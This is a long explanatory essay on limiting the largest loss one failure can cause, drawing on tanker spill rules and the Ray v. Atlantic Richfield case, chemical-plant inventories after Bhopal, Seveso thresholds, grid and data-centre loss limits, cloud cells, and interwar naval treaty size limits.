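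Congress had already chosen the double hull in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and MARPOL required it or an equivalent design on tankers delivered from July 1996. For tankers delivered since the start of 2010, MARPOL's Regulation 23 has replaced the 30,000-cubic-metre limit with a limit on average oil outflow. The designer averages the outflow from many possible collisions and groundings, weighted by their probability, and divides the average by the ship's cargo capacity. The maximum is 1.5% for ships that carry up to 200,000 cubic metres and falls gradually to 1.2% for ships that carry 400,000 or more.

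The permitted average is therefore 3,000 cubic metres for the first ship and 4,800 for the second. The old rule set the same limit for both ships on roughly the worst spill from one hole. The new rule limits the expected spill from an accident, and the limit is higher for larger ships. It is probably the better guide to a good design because it weights every accident by its likelihood, but it doesn't cap any single spill.

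### Washington's limit on whole ships

The Washington legislature worried that a tanker could spill its entire cargo in Puget Sound, an inlet of the Pacific with more than 200 islands, 2,000 miles of shoreline and, in the 1970s, six oil refineries. The state's Tanker Law of 1975 banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons from the sound. Tankers between 40,000 and 125,000 tons could enter if they had certain safety features, such as double bottoms and twin propellers, or if tugs escorted them.

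Atlantic Richfield (ARCO), an oil company with a refinery on the Sound, sued on the day the law took effect, and the case reached the Supreme Court. The hearing transcript, *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Company* (1977), is a rare record of officials explaining where a size limit came from. One justice asked whether the legislators had chosen 125,000 tons arbitrarily.

Slade Gorton, the state's attorney general, answered that they had debated what would happen if a ship lost all its oil. They believed that a spill above some size would ruin the whole area and that the state could not clean it up. They hoped that a spill from a ship of up to 125,000 tons, however bad, would not be "an irretrievable one".

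This reasoning bases a size limit on the largest loss a victim can recover from, but the legislators had not measured that loss and could only hope that their limit was low enough. There is reason to doubt that it was. Gorton told the court that the law rested on a well-founded fear of another Torrey Canyon, yet the limit would have allowed a ship of that size, about 120,000 tons, to enter the Sound.

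The 125,000-ton limit did fit the local geography. Rosario Strait, the main channel to ARCO's refinery, is 60 feet deep at its shallowest, and a loaded tanker needs 52 feet of water at 120,000 tons and 61 feet at 190,000 tons. Only ARCO's refinery could receive ships of 125,000 tons, and just 15 of its 105 tanker deliveries of crude oil between 1972 and 1975 came in larger ones. The limit therefore cost little. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in his partial dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling that carrying Alaskan oil in a 120,000-ton ship instead of a 150,000-ton one added 2 to 4 cents a barrel, and that the ban had not reduced the amount of oil the refineries processed.

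Gorton defended the limit on two grounds. He argued first that large tankers were more likely to have accidents because they are harder to handle. At 16 knots, a tanker of 120,000 tons takes two and a half miles to stop, and one of 190,000 tons takes three and a half. One justice objected that a canoe in a strong wind on Rosario Strait is much smaller than a tanker and much harder to control. Gorton agreed, but replied that a canoe would not endanger the environment.

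That reply amounted to his second argument, which didn't depend on how often ships have accidents. A larger ship can spill more oil, and the state wanted "a reasonable ceiling on the most serious oil spill disaster" that could happen in the Sound.

Richard Sherwood, for ARCO, replied that the refineries would need the same amount of oil whatever the limit, so seven ships of 20,000 tons would have to replace one of 140,000, creating more chances of an accident. He added that most spills involve far less than a ship's whole cargo. He also cited a federal report, apparently the one from the Office of Technology Assessment, as finding no evidence that large tankers created a danger of greater spills than a larger number of small ones. That report said only that small tankers in crowded ports might have a greater overall effect than supertankers, and that the relative damage needed clarification.

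The two sides had agreed, in a joint statement of facts, that experts differed in good faith on whether a few large tankers or many small ones would spill more oil. But when Justice Byron White suggested that a Torrey Canyon four times as big would have been a worse disaster, Sherwood said he thought that was right.

The state lost on other grounds in *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1978), where six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law pre-empted the size limit, leaving the state no power to set one. They concluded that Congress wanted a single federal authority to decide on tanker size. The Coast Guard had already limited size through an unwritten local rule, which allowed no more than one ship of 70,000 tons through Rosario Strait at a time and lowered the figure to about 40,000 tons in bad weather. The Court let the state's tug-escort requirement stand because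 no federal official had yet decided whether to require escorts.

The ruling settled who could impose a limit but not whether a limit was wise. Eight days later, the US Secretary of Transportation reinstated the 125,000-ton limit as a temporary federal rule. The department extended the rule twice, and it was still in force in 1981, according to *Puget Sound Tanker Size Optimization*, a study for the Coast Guard by Rath, McKenzie and colleagues (1981).

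### Few large ships or many small ones

The Coast Guard commissioned that study because it had to decide whether to make the limit permanent, and the experts still disagreed. Rath and colleagues collected data on 190 spills worldwide from accidents that broke open a tanker's hull between 1976 and 1979. They compared these with the movements of 4,055 tankers, which made about 350,000 port calls in the same years. They measured traffic by adding up each ship's deadweight at every port call, so the total reflects the capacity that passed through ports, not the oil delivered.

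One of the boundaries between their size classes falls at 123,100 tons, close to Washington's limit. Grouping the ships on either side of it gives this comparison:

| | Up to 123,100 tons | Above 123,100 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Spills from broken hulls | 160 | 30 |
| Spills per billion tons of traffic | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| Average spill | 5,100 tons | 23,200 tons |
| Oil lost per million tons of traffic | 62 tons | 46 tons |

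For the same traffic, the larger ships had about a seventh as many spills. Their spills were more than four times as big, but the ships still lost about a quarter less oil overall. The figures therefore tend to support ARCO on average loss.

They don't put much weight on the ranking. The largest single spill in the data was 275,000 tons, about a fifth of all the oil lost from broken hulls in those four years. One more spill that size would have raised the larger ships' loss to 65 tons per million and reversed the ranking. A few large spills generally account for much of the oil lost. In US waters in the 1980s, tankers spilled an average of about 9,000 tons a year, according to the National Research Council, but the worst year accounted for 40,000, more than two fifths of the decade's total. Four years of data therefore give a fair idea of how often tankers spill oil but little idea of how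 much they spill.

The relationships that Rath and colleagues fitted to the data explain why the totals are so close. Across the world fleet, the number of spills followed the number of port calls, and the size of the ship made no clear difference to it. The average volume of a spill from a broken hull, in tons, was

348 + 0.0652 × deadweight,

which is nearly proportional to the size of the ship. A tanker of 125,000 tons would lose about 8,500 tons on average, or 7% of what it could carry. By the break-even formula, splitting a cargo among smaller ships should then leave the expected loss about where it was.

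Tankers spill oil not only in wrecks but also while loading, unloading and cleaning tanks. Rath and colleagues counted 1,735 of these operational spills, about one for every 200 port calls. The spills averaged 224 tons, and their size was unrelated to the size of the ship. The damage exponent for this kind of spill is therefore zero, so seven ships will lose seven times as much oil in this way as one ship, whatever their sizes.

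In Sherwood's example, these averages give an expected loss of about 5 tons of oil from a broken hull and 1 ton from operations for one port call by a ship of 140,000 tons. For seven calls by ships of 20,000 tons, they give about 6 tons from broken hulls and 8 from operations. Sherwood was right about the expected loss, since the small ships would spill more than twice as much on average, 14 tons against 6. But Gorton was right about the worst loss, because the most that any one of the small ships could lose is 20,000 tons instead of 140,000.

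For Puget Sound, Rath and colleagues built a model that also accounted for the average size of the ships using a port. In the model, expected spillage was lowest when ships averaged about 70,000 tons, compared with the 51,000-ton average of the ships then using the Sound. The expected loss from broken hulls was about 240 tons a year at the best average size and 404 tons for the existing mix. The evidence was thin, since it came from 68 spills across 60 groups of ports, and the Sound had no hull-breaking spills in those years.

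The figure of 70,000 tons refers to the average ship, and a limit at that level would have pushed the average well below it. Rath and colleagues concluded that a limit meant to minimise average spillage should be above 70,000 tons, but they could not find the best figure. They also suggested that raising the existing limit somewhat might reduce the expected loss. They had no estimate of the risk of very large spills, which was why the legislature had wanted a limit.

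### Dividing the ship and limiting the ship

Under Washington's limit on ship size, two tankers of 125,000 tons would replace one of 250,000. MARPOL's old outflow limit is 30,000 cubic metres for all three ships, so their designers must hold the spill from a single hole to the same size. Washington's limit therefore doesn't make that kind of spill smaller, and it makes such spills about twice as frequent because it doubles the number of port calls. It helps only when a ship loses most of its cargo, because the most that can spill is then 125,000 tons instead of 250,000.

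A tanker's internal walls can fail to keep a spill within the outflow limit. The Exxon Valdez, a tanker of about 210,000 tons, tore open eight of its eleven cargo tanks on a reef and lost about 37,000 tons of oil. That is more than 40,000 cubic metres, and the limit for a ship of its size was 30,000. The damage was far longer than the hole that designers have to assume. Even so, about four fifths of the cargo stayed on board.

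The Amoco Cadiz, which was slightly larger, ran aground off Brittany in 1978, broke up in heavy seas and lost its entire cargo of about 220,000 tons. Its separate tanks would have limited the spill from a small hole, but they all depended on one hull. More walls between the tanks would not have reduced the loss, but a smaller ship would have carried less oil.

A limit on the size of ships can cap the oil spilled in a total loss, but a limit on the size of tanks can't, because a ship's tanks share one hull. Separate ships can still collide, though, and if a size limit doubles the number of ships in a channel, the number of pairs that could collide goes up about fourfold. The largest tanker spill on record began in 1979 when two loaded supertankers, the Atlantic Empress and the Aegean Captain, collided off Tobago. The Coast Guard's rule for Rosario Strait addressed that danger by keeping large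 ships from meeting there.

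## Chemical plants, power grids and cloud services: limiting what one failure can release

A tanker exists to carry oil, so regulators could divide its cargo but not eliminate it. A chemical plant often has more choice, because it may store a dangerous substance only for convenience. Engineers of power grids and cloud services also limit how much service a single fault can interrupt, although these systems hold no such stock.

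### Inherent safety

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Three years later Trevor Kletz, a safety engineer at the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, Kletz argued that companies should remove hazards where they can, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to control them. Engineers now call this approach inherent safety.

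Its first rule is to minimise the amount of the dangerous substance kept on site. NSPE, the US society of professional engineers, gives Flixborough as an example. The works had six large reactors full of hot, pressurised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. A newer process uses cyclohexane as a gas and needs far less of it at any one time. Ideally, the stock is so small that it hardly matters if all of it escapes.

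Keeping smaller stocks can also save money, because the equipment can be smaller too. Tanker owners had no such incentive to add walls between tanks, because the extra walls made shipping more expensive.

### Bhopal

The standard example of an unnecessary stockpile is the methyl isocyanate (MIC) at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. MIC is a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts with water, giving off heat. The plant stored it in three underground tanks of 18,000 US gallons each (Hoff 2023, *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects*), and each tank could hold roughly 60 tonnes.

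On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into one of the tanks. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how one defence after another failed:

- The refrigeration that should have slowed the reaction was in use elsewhere in the plant.
- The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was not running.
- The flare tower, which should have burned off the rest, was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
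- The water curtain, a last line of sprays, was too small for such a release and also corroded.

More than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC) drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The gas reportedly killed close to 3,800 people immediately, and an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people later fell ill, became disabled or died early.

The plant's four defences were separate on paper but had a common cause of failure, because one management ran them all. Investigators blamed that management for poor maintenance, thin staffing and ignored warnings. A smaller stock would have limited the release even under bad management.

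The Bhopal plant made methyl isocyanate (MIC) in one step and used it up in another. Storing MIC between the two steps let one continue while the other was down. Kletz called this storage convenient but not essential, in an article quoted on Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. If the plant had used MIC as it was made, Kletz wrote, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. The plant was not making any MIC on the night of the accident, so without storage there would have been almost none on the site to leak.

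According to Kletz, many companies cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year. In 1985 DuPont began making MIC at its plant in LaPorte, Texas, without storing it.

Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which later belonged to Bayer, changed more slowly. In August 2008 an explosion there killed two workers within 80 feet of a tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of MIC. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, reports that Bayer then promised to cut the site's stock from about 200,000 pounds to 40,000, which is still about half of what escaped at Bhopal. Bayer chose an amount that would let it keep making its remaining products, and the neighbours might not have survived a release of that size.

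### The Seveso quantities

European law allows large stocks of dangerous substances but places extra duties on the sites that hold them. The rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) lists two threshold quantities for most of the substances it covers. A site that reaches the lower threshold must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the upper one must also produce a safety report and emergency plans.

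| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol and similar fuels | 2,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Phosgene | 0.3 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| Methyl isocyanate | 0.15 tonnes (single figure) | 0.15 tonnes (single figure) |

The figure for MIC is so low that Bayer's reduced stock of 40,000 pounds, about 18 tonnes, would have exceeded it 120 times over.

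The thresholds apply to the total amount of each substance on the site, so an operator can't avoid the duties by dividing a substance among several small containers. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator must still divide each quantity by its threshold and add up the results, and the duties apply if the sum is 1 or more. The operator calculates separate sums for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards.

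A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene, both toxic gases, has a lower-tier sum of 6/10 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.1, so it is covered. Its upper-tier sum is 6/25 + 0.15/0.75 = 0.44, so the stricter duties don't apply.

The explosives rules let an owner count well-separated stores individually, but the Seveso rules require an operator to count almost everything on a site together. The operator may leave out a substance only if the amount on site is no more than 2% of the threshold quantity and is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. This is cautious, because it assumes that everything on the site might fail together. But a company with two distant sites could keep 9 tonnes of chlorine at each and stay below the lower threshold at both.

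### Whether smaller stocks only move the risk

Safety engineers' main worry about small stocks is that they mean more deliveries, start-ups and handling. ARCO's lawyer made a similar argument about small tankers, and this argument can be correct about expected loss.

Suppose a chemical plant uses 1,000 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year and refills its tank each time it runs out. The full tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing all its contents, and each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spilling half a tonne.

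| Tank size | Deliveries a year | Expected loss from tank | Expected loss from deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 20 | 5 kg a year | 1 kg a year | 6 kg a year |
| 20 tonnes | 50 | 2 kg a year | 2.5 kg a year | 4.5 kg a year |
| 5 tonnes | 200 | 0.5 kg a year | 10 kg a year | 10.5 kg a year |

Shrinking the tank from 50 tonnes to 20 lowers the expected loss, but shrinking it further to 5 more than doubles the expected loss, because most of it then comes from spills during deliveries. The largest possible loss from the tank still falls with each reduction, from 50 tonnes to 5. The harm from the extra spills depends on the substance, since half a tonne of petrol is a nuisance but the same amount of MIC is more than three times the Seveso quantity.

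Start-ups are risky because temperatures, pressures and flows are all changing at once. The plant in Institute stopped production in reaction to the Bhopal disaster. In 1985, shortly after restarting, it released aldicarb oxime, another chemical used to make pesticides, and about 100 people went to hospital. The National Research Council reports the timing but does not say that the restart caused the release. The case fits the worry about start-ups, but it is weak evidence against small stocks, partly since the plant had not stopped because its stocks had run low.

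The best solution is to remove the handling along with the stock. A plant that makes a substance and uses it immediately needs no deliveries or storage tank for it, as at LaPorte. Something similar happened at Institute, where workers had moved MIC every day from the main store to a smaller tank above ground. Bayer no longer needed the smaller tank after it stopped making two of its pesticides, according to the National Research Council. This also ended the daily transfers.

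Where a company can't do this, it has to choose between a lower average loss and a lower worst-case loss. If releasing the full tank could kill thousands of people, a few more small spills are probably worth accepting, provided they stay small.

### The largest loss a power grid must cover

A power grid must match supply to demand every second. In Britain, the current alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz) when the two match. If a large power station fails, the frequency falls, and if it reaches 48.8 Hz, automatic switches begin to cut off customers to keep the whole system from collapsing.

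Britain's grid rules limit how much supply one fault may remove. The limits are 1,320 megawatts (MW) for ordinary faults and 1,800 MW for infrequent ones, according to Bell (2026), *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for the energy regulator Ofgem. Until 2014 they were 1,000 and 1,320 MW. A power station may exceed these limits if its parts have separate connections to the grid. Generators that share a circuit breaker count as one.

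NESO, Britain's grid operator, has to keep the system stable after the largest such loss. It can hold more reserve power, turn down the largest source, or slow the fall in frequency by adding inertia, which is the energy stored in heavy spinning machines. The largest possible loss changes with what is running. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) put it at 1,600 MW on 14 June, and NESO put it at 1,500 MW on 26 June.

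The cost of protection depends heavily on that one number. Just after a loss, the frequency falls at a rate of

(power lost × 50) / (2 × stored energy) Hz per second.

NESO wants to keep the rate at which frequency falls to 0.5 hertz per second. After a loss of 1,800 MW, this requires 90,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy on the grid, since 1,800 × 50 / (2 × 90,000) is 0.5. The failed unit also removes about 12,000 megawatt-seconds, so the grid must start with 102,000. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) proposed this as the new minimum and estimated the cost of managing frequency at £173 million a year. If the largest loss were 1,320 MW, the grid would need only 66,000 megawatt-seconds after the fault. A size limit therefore reduces the cost that a very large unit imposes on everyone else who uses the grid.

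Some of the British limits become stricter when faults are more likely. If a fault takes out both circuits of an overhead line, the limit on lost supply to customers is normally 1,500 MW. In storms, when faults on a line can be thousands of times as frequent, the limit drops to 300 MW if the operator can achieve that without significant cost.

These rules cover one fault at a time. NESO advised against paying to protect the grid from every case of simultaneous losses, because this would take more fast reserve than the market could supply. It estimated that the grid's frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years under its proposals.

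On 9 August 2019, a short circuit on a single overhead line caused a brief dip in voltage, and two large generating units that should have kept running disconnected. Many small generators disconnected too, probably because their own protective devices responded incorrectly to the disturbance. Automatic switches then cut off customers, and the event affected more than a million of them, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). No single unit had to exceed the limit for this to happen, because the units all reacted to the same fault.

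### Data centres that disconnect together

Grids can also fail if they suddenly lose demand, which drives the frequency up. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, began to worry about this as data centres grew. In 2022 the largest connection request was for 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. By late 2024 requests for 2 to 4 GW were arriving regularly, according to ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2024). If a project connected at a single point, one fault there would remove its whole load, so ERCOT proposed a limit on the load at each point.

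The proposed figure was 1 GW. Google asked for it to be removed, and other participants questioned whether it was the right number. According to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025), the operator answered that the grid needed some limit and that ERCOT would revisit the figure once newer studies were ready.

A limit per connection point works only if the sites fail separately, and data centres often don't. Many switch to backup power when the grid voltage dips, and a dip reaches every site in the area at once. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 that led numerous data centres to switch over together, removing about 3,000 MW of demand. Two years earlier, a similar fault had removed 1,500 MW.

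The Texas grid can lose at most 3,200 MW of demand at once and keep its frequency stable. ERCOT (2026) identified four groups of large sites that could each drop more than that after a voltage dip if every site in the group were drawing its full approved power. None of the groups was yet using that much. ERCOT's *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) describes what might happen if a group did pass the limit. Planners would first look for a network improvement costing less than $200 million. If they found none, they might limit how much new load could connect, and operators could cut demand in real time. The proposal, still pending in June 2026, would apply the 3,200 MW limit to the combined demand of all the sites that one fault can disconnect, whoever owns them.

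### Cells in cloud computing

Cloud companies can limit the size of each system by running many complete copies, called cells, and assigning each customer to one of them, instead of running one large system for all customers. *What is a cell-based architecture?*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, compares this design to the watertight walls that stop one hole from flooding a ship's hull.

AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* explains that every cell has a fixed maximum size. A service grows by adding cells. With 100 equal cells, a fault that stays inside one affects 1% of customers. The maximum also makes testing easier, because engineers can test a cell at the largest size it will reach.

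Cells can't be fully independent, because customers need a way to reach the right one. In AWS's design, all customers first connect to a shared routing layer. If that layer fails, they may be unable to reach cells that are still working. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the shared layer very simple, but they can't eliminate the risk.

Updates can also spread a fault to every cell. Suppose engineers update one of 100 cells every hour, and a bad update takes two hours to detect. They will lose two cells before they can stop, instead of the 100 they would lose by updating every cell at once. But hourly updates take more than four days to reach all the cells, which is a long time to leave the last ones without an urgent security fix. Developers who release AI models in stages face a similar choice.

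Gradual updates don't catch every fault. Google Cloud had a worldwide outage on 12 June 2025, although each region ran its own copy of Service Control, the system that checks whether a customer's request is allowed. According to Google's incident report, engineers had updated these copies region by region two weeks earlier. The new code had a bug that only certain data could trigger, so the gradual release didn't expose it. On 12 June Google added a policy with blank fields, and its database copied the policy to every region within seconds, which triggered the bug and crashed Service Control in all of them.

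### Where the limits worked

Minimising the total stock on a site is the most dependable of these limits because it relies on the fewest assumptions. If a plant holds only a few kilograms of MIC, any release will be small even if every physical safeguard and every manager fails at once. Limits on generators, data centres and cells divide the total without reducing it, so they work only while the parts stay separate.

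Both kinds of limit need a measure that tracks the harm. A tonne of one chemical can do far more harm than a tonne of another, so the Seveso duties begin at a much smaller quantity of MIC than of chlorine. Grid operators have an easier task, because a megawatt lost from one power station has much the same effect on frequency as a megawatt lost from another. There is no table comparable to Seveso's for how much harm a given number of FLOP can do.

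Separation is harder to verify than size. An inspector can read a tank's volume from a drawing, but the weakness in Britain and Virginia was in the settings of protective equipment, which mattered only when the voltage dipped. At Google, the weakness was a database that was working as designed. Limiting the size of each unit reduced the loss when a fault began inside one unit and stayed within its boundary. When a fault reached many units at once, the loss depended on how many reacted the same way.

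## Warships built under a size ceiling

Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers built warships under size limits, and the results show how much capability designers can add to a ship without making it larger. Unlike the owner of an oil tank at its legal size, who gains nothing by filling it with something more dangerous, a navy whose battleship has reached the limit has a strong reason to fit better guns and armour, because its rivals will.

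### Two limits in one treaty

After the First World War, the United States and Japan both had large battleship programmes, and Britain was too close to bankruptcy to outbuild them, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The three countries met France and Italy in Washington, and all five signed a treaty in February 1922. Its preamble gives its aims as peace and relief from "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, Treaty Series, 1924).

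The treaty limited how large each kind of surface warship could be. For the two largest kinds, it also limited each navy's total tonnage. All figures are in tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Kind of ship | Size limit | Total, US and Britain (each) | Total, Japan | Total, France and Italy (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
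| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers and other surface warships | 10,000 | none | none | none |

The United States could therefore replace its old battleships with 15 of the largest permitted size, and Japan could have nine.

As in the fuel depot example, each limit closed a gap that the other would have left. Under an aggregate limit alone, a navy could have put its 525,000 tons into ten ships of 52,500 tons, each able to outgun any existing ship, and its rivals would have had to replace their own ships to keep up. France and Italy each added a note to the treaty reserving the right to divide their tonnage as they liked within the two limits.

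Cruisers initially had no limit on total tonnage. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the US delegation proposed one, but Britain refused because it believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps major who taught history at the Naval Academy, describes a race to build cruisers that began immediately. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, and the United States had 155,000. The London treaty of 1930 then limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

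Navies also treated the size limit on cruisers as a target, building new ones as close to 10,000 tons as they could (StMU Research Scholars, a site for student research). The naval historian Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers (quoted in Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons*).

The negotiators also had to agree on what to weigh. American delegates objected to counting fuel, because their ships needed fuel to cross the Pacific and would have had less weight left for guns and armour than Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. The treaty therefore used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Navies then looked for other weights to leave out. One trick, according to Naval Gazing, was to keep the compartments that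 protected a ship against torpedoes dry most of the time, so that the liquid in them didn't count.

### Three ships and their declared weights

Italy's first treaty cruisers, the Trento class, put speed ahead of armour. The designers of a later Italian cruiser, Zara, wanted a 200 mm armour belt, but that design would have been almost 4,000 tons over the limit, according to Navypedia, an online reference on warships. They cut the belt to 150 mm and left out the torpedo tubes. They also lowered the hull, which saved hundreds of tons but made the ship worse in rough seas, and fitted lighter machinery of a type developed for scout cruisers.

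The finished class had engines of 95,000 horsepower, compared with 150,000 in the Trentos, and armour almost twice as thick, according to *Italian Cruisers*. But the savings were not enough to keep Zara within the treaty limit. Military Wiki's *Zara-class cruiser* gives her standard displacement as 11,870 metric tons, or about 11,700 of the treaty's tons, although Italy declared 10,000.

Japan's cruiser Mogami carried fifteen 155 mm guns, and its designers aimed for 37 knots. Japan declared a displacement of 8,500 tons. The designers welded the hull to save weight, but by 1931 the design had reached 9,500 tons, Navypedia reports. That was still below the size limit for a single cruiser, but the London treaty also limited the total tonnage of Japan's cruisers of this kind, so declaring a low figure for each ship left more tonnage for others. When British intelligence passed on the declared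 weight in 1935, the Royal Navy's chief designer said the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard.

The designers had tried to fit too much into the ship. It carried so much weight high up that it was unstable, and welds in the hull cracked when the crew tested the guns. Repairs brought the displacement to about 11,200 tons. Pressure to get more out of a limited size had made this ship less safe, which matters for any limit meant to prevent disasters.

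The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga began as battlecruisers, which the treaty would otherwise have required the US to scrap. One clause let each country convert two such ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy could not make effective carriers at that weight, so it relied on another clause, which allowed 3,000 extra tons on existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. For almost their whole careers, the Navy listed both carriers at 33,000 tons, with a note about the allowance.

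| Ship | Size limit | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara (Italy) | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons | about 11,700 tons |
| Mogami (Japan) | 10,000 tons | 8,500 tons | about 11,200 tons, after repairs |
| Lexington (United States) | 33,000 tons | 33,000 tons | 36,000 tons |

Mogami exceeded its declared weight by 32%, which was probably close to the most a navy could get away with. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide about 30% by reporting a false draught (how deep the ship sits in the water), and that anything more would become increasingly obvious. Rivals who suspected cheating still had little to gain by complaining. Navy General Board, another naval history site, explains that accusing a government of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had solid evidence.

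The cheating seems to have made little difference in war. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra weight of Japan's cruisers decided any battle, and attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons.

Leaving the treaty was a more effective way around the limit. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice and began designing the Yamato class, battleships about twice the permitted size. It laid down the first ship in 1937, after the limits had lapsed. Britain, France and the United States had kept a 35,000-ton limit in a new treaty, but in 1938 they raised it to 45,000 tons.

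By then, designers had found that they could build a more capable ship within the old limit than they had expected. British naval officials at first believed that a fast battleship with 16-inch guns and enough armour to withstand similar guns could not be built within 35,000 tons. Studies in 1937 and 1938 showed that this was barely possible, with some compromises. American designers reached a similar conclusion and produced the South Dakota class, which Naval Gazing (2019) describes as the best of the treaty battleships.

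### The case for many small ships

In 1902 J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, worked out the mathematics of a gun battle between two fleets. He later used it to consider whether a navy should build one ship or two from a given quantity of steel, guns and engines. His equations implied that, to match the pair, the single ship would have to be twice as strong as either of them in both attack and defence. Chase thought a ship of twice the weight might well carry twice the guns, but doubted that it could withstand twice the damage.

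Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, extended this kind of analysis to missiles, which arrive in bursts instead of a steady stream. In the model that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out, fleet A has A ships and fleet B has B ships. Each ship in fleet A fires m well-aimed missiles, can stop d incoming ones, and is out of action after h hits. The same letters with a dash describe the ships in fleet B. If both fleets fire at once,

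ships lost by B = (m·A − d′·B) / h′

ships lost by A = (m′·B − d·A) / h.

The numerator of each fraction is the number of missiles that get through. Dividing it by the number of hits each ship can take gives the number of ships put out of action. A negative result means the defence stopped every missile, and no fleet can lose more ships than it has.

Cowden's *Distributed Maritime Operations* works through a battle between two fleets, each with six identical 8,000-ton ships. Each ship fires eight missiles, can stop six incoming ones, and is out of action after 2.64 hits. Each fleet therefore fires 48 missiles and stops 36 of the other's. The remaining 12 hit, putting 12/2.64 = 4.55 ships out of action on each side.

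If every ship in one fleet could stop just one more missile, only six would get through and that fleet's losses would halve. Firing first is an even bigger advantage, because a fleet that is hit first and reduced to the equivalent of 1.45 ships has fewer than 12 missiles to fire back, and its undamaged opponent can stop all of them.

In the model's best-known result, a fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power (the number of hits a ship can take) to lose the same fraction of its ships as its opponent. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, writes that the number of ships is the attribute that most consistently gives a fleet an advantage.

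Cowden's figures can show why this is hard for large ships. Suppose six of the 8,000-ton ships meet three 16,000-ton ships, so both fleets have the same total tonnage. Cowden uses a rule that the number of hits a ship can take rises with the cube root of its displacement, so doubling a ship's weight lets it take only about 26% more hits.

| Each large ship, compared with a small one | Small ships lost (of 6) | Large ships lost (of 3) |
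|---|---|---|
| Twice the missiles, defence and toughness | 4.55 | 2.27 |
| Twice the missiles and defence, 26% tougher | 4.55 | 3 |
| No better in any way | 0 | 3 |

In the first case, each fleet loses 76% of its strength. In the second, the fleet of large ships matches the small ships' firepower and defence ton for ton but is completely destroyed, because it can't absorb as many hits. By the same rule, eight ships of 1,000 tons can take four times as many hits as one ship of 8,000 tons.

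The cube-root rule is rough, but the evidence supports its direction. Hughes cites data, mostly from the Second World War, showing that large warships could take far less damage than their size would suggest. The rest of the model is harder to check. One of Hughes's students, Thomas Beall, used simple models of this kind to reproduce 14 battles from the two world wars fairly well, but he had to put in what had actually happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Nobody had yet fired a mass salvo of modern missiles at a naval force when the Center for Maritime Strategy reviewed the fighting in the Red Sea.

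Small ships also have to fight together to get this advantage. If one of Cowden's fleets splits into two groups of three, the other fleet can fire half its missiles at each group in turn. The united fleet still puts 4.55 ships out of action in total, but loses none of its own, because each group fires only 24 missiles and it can stop 36.

### What a small hull cannot carry

The salvo model starts with both fleets already in range of each other and leaves out the fuel needed to get there and the ability to keep working in bad weather. A small ship that can't reach the battle doesn't count toward the number of ships in the equation.

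Designers under the treaties often sacrificed seakeeping, range and living space first. The lower hull of the Italian cruiser Zara was one example. In 1925 the US Navy drew up a cruiser with a raised deck at the bow for better seakeeping, but left this feature out of its first treaty cruisers, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *10000 Ton Light Cruiser with Forecastle*. Designers of 35,000-ton battleships also compromised on range and living space. When the US Navy wanted a battleship faster than the South Dakotas, its first sketches exceeded 49,000 tons.

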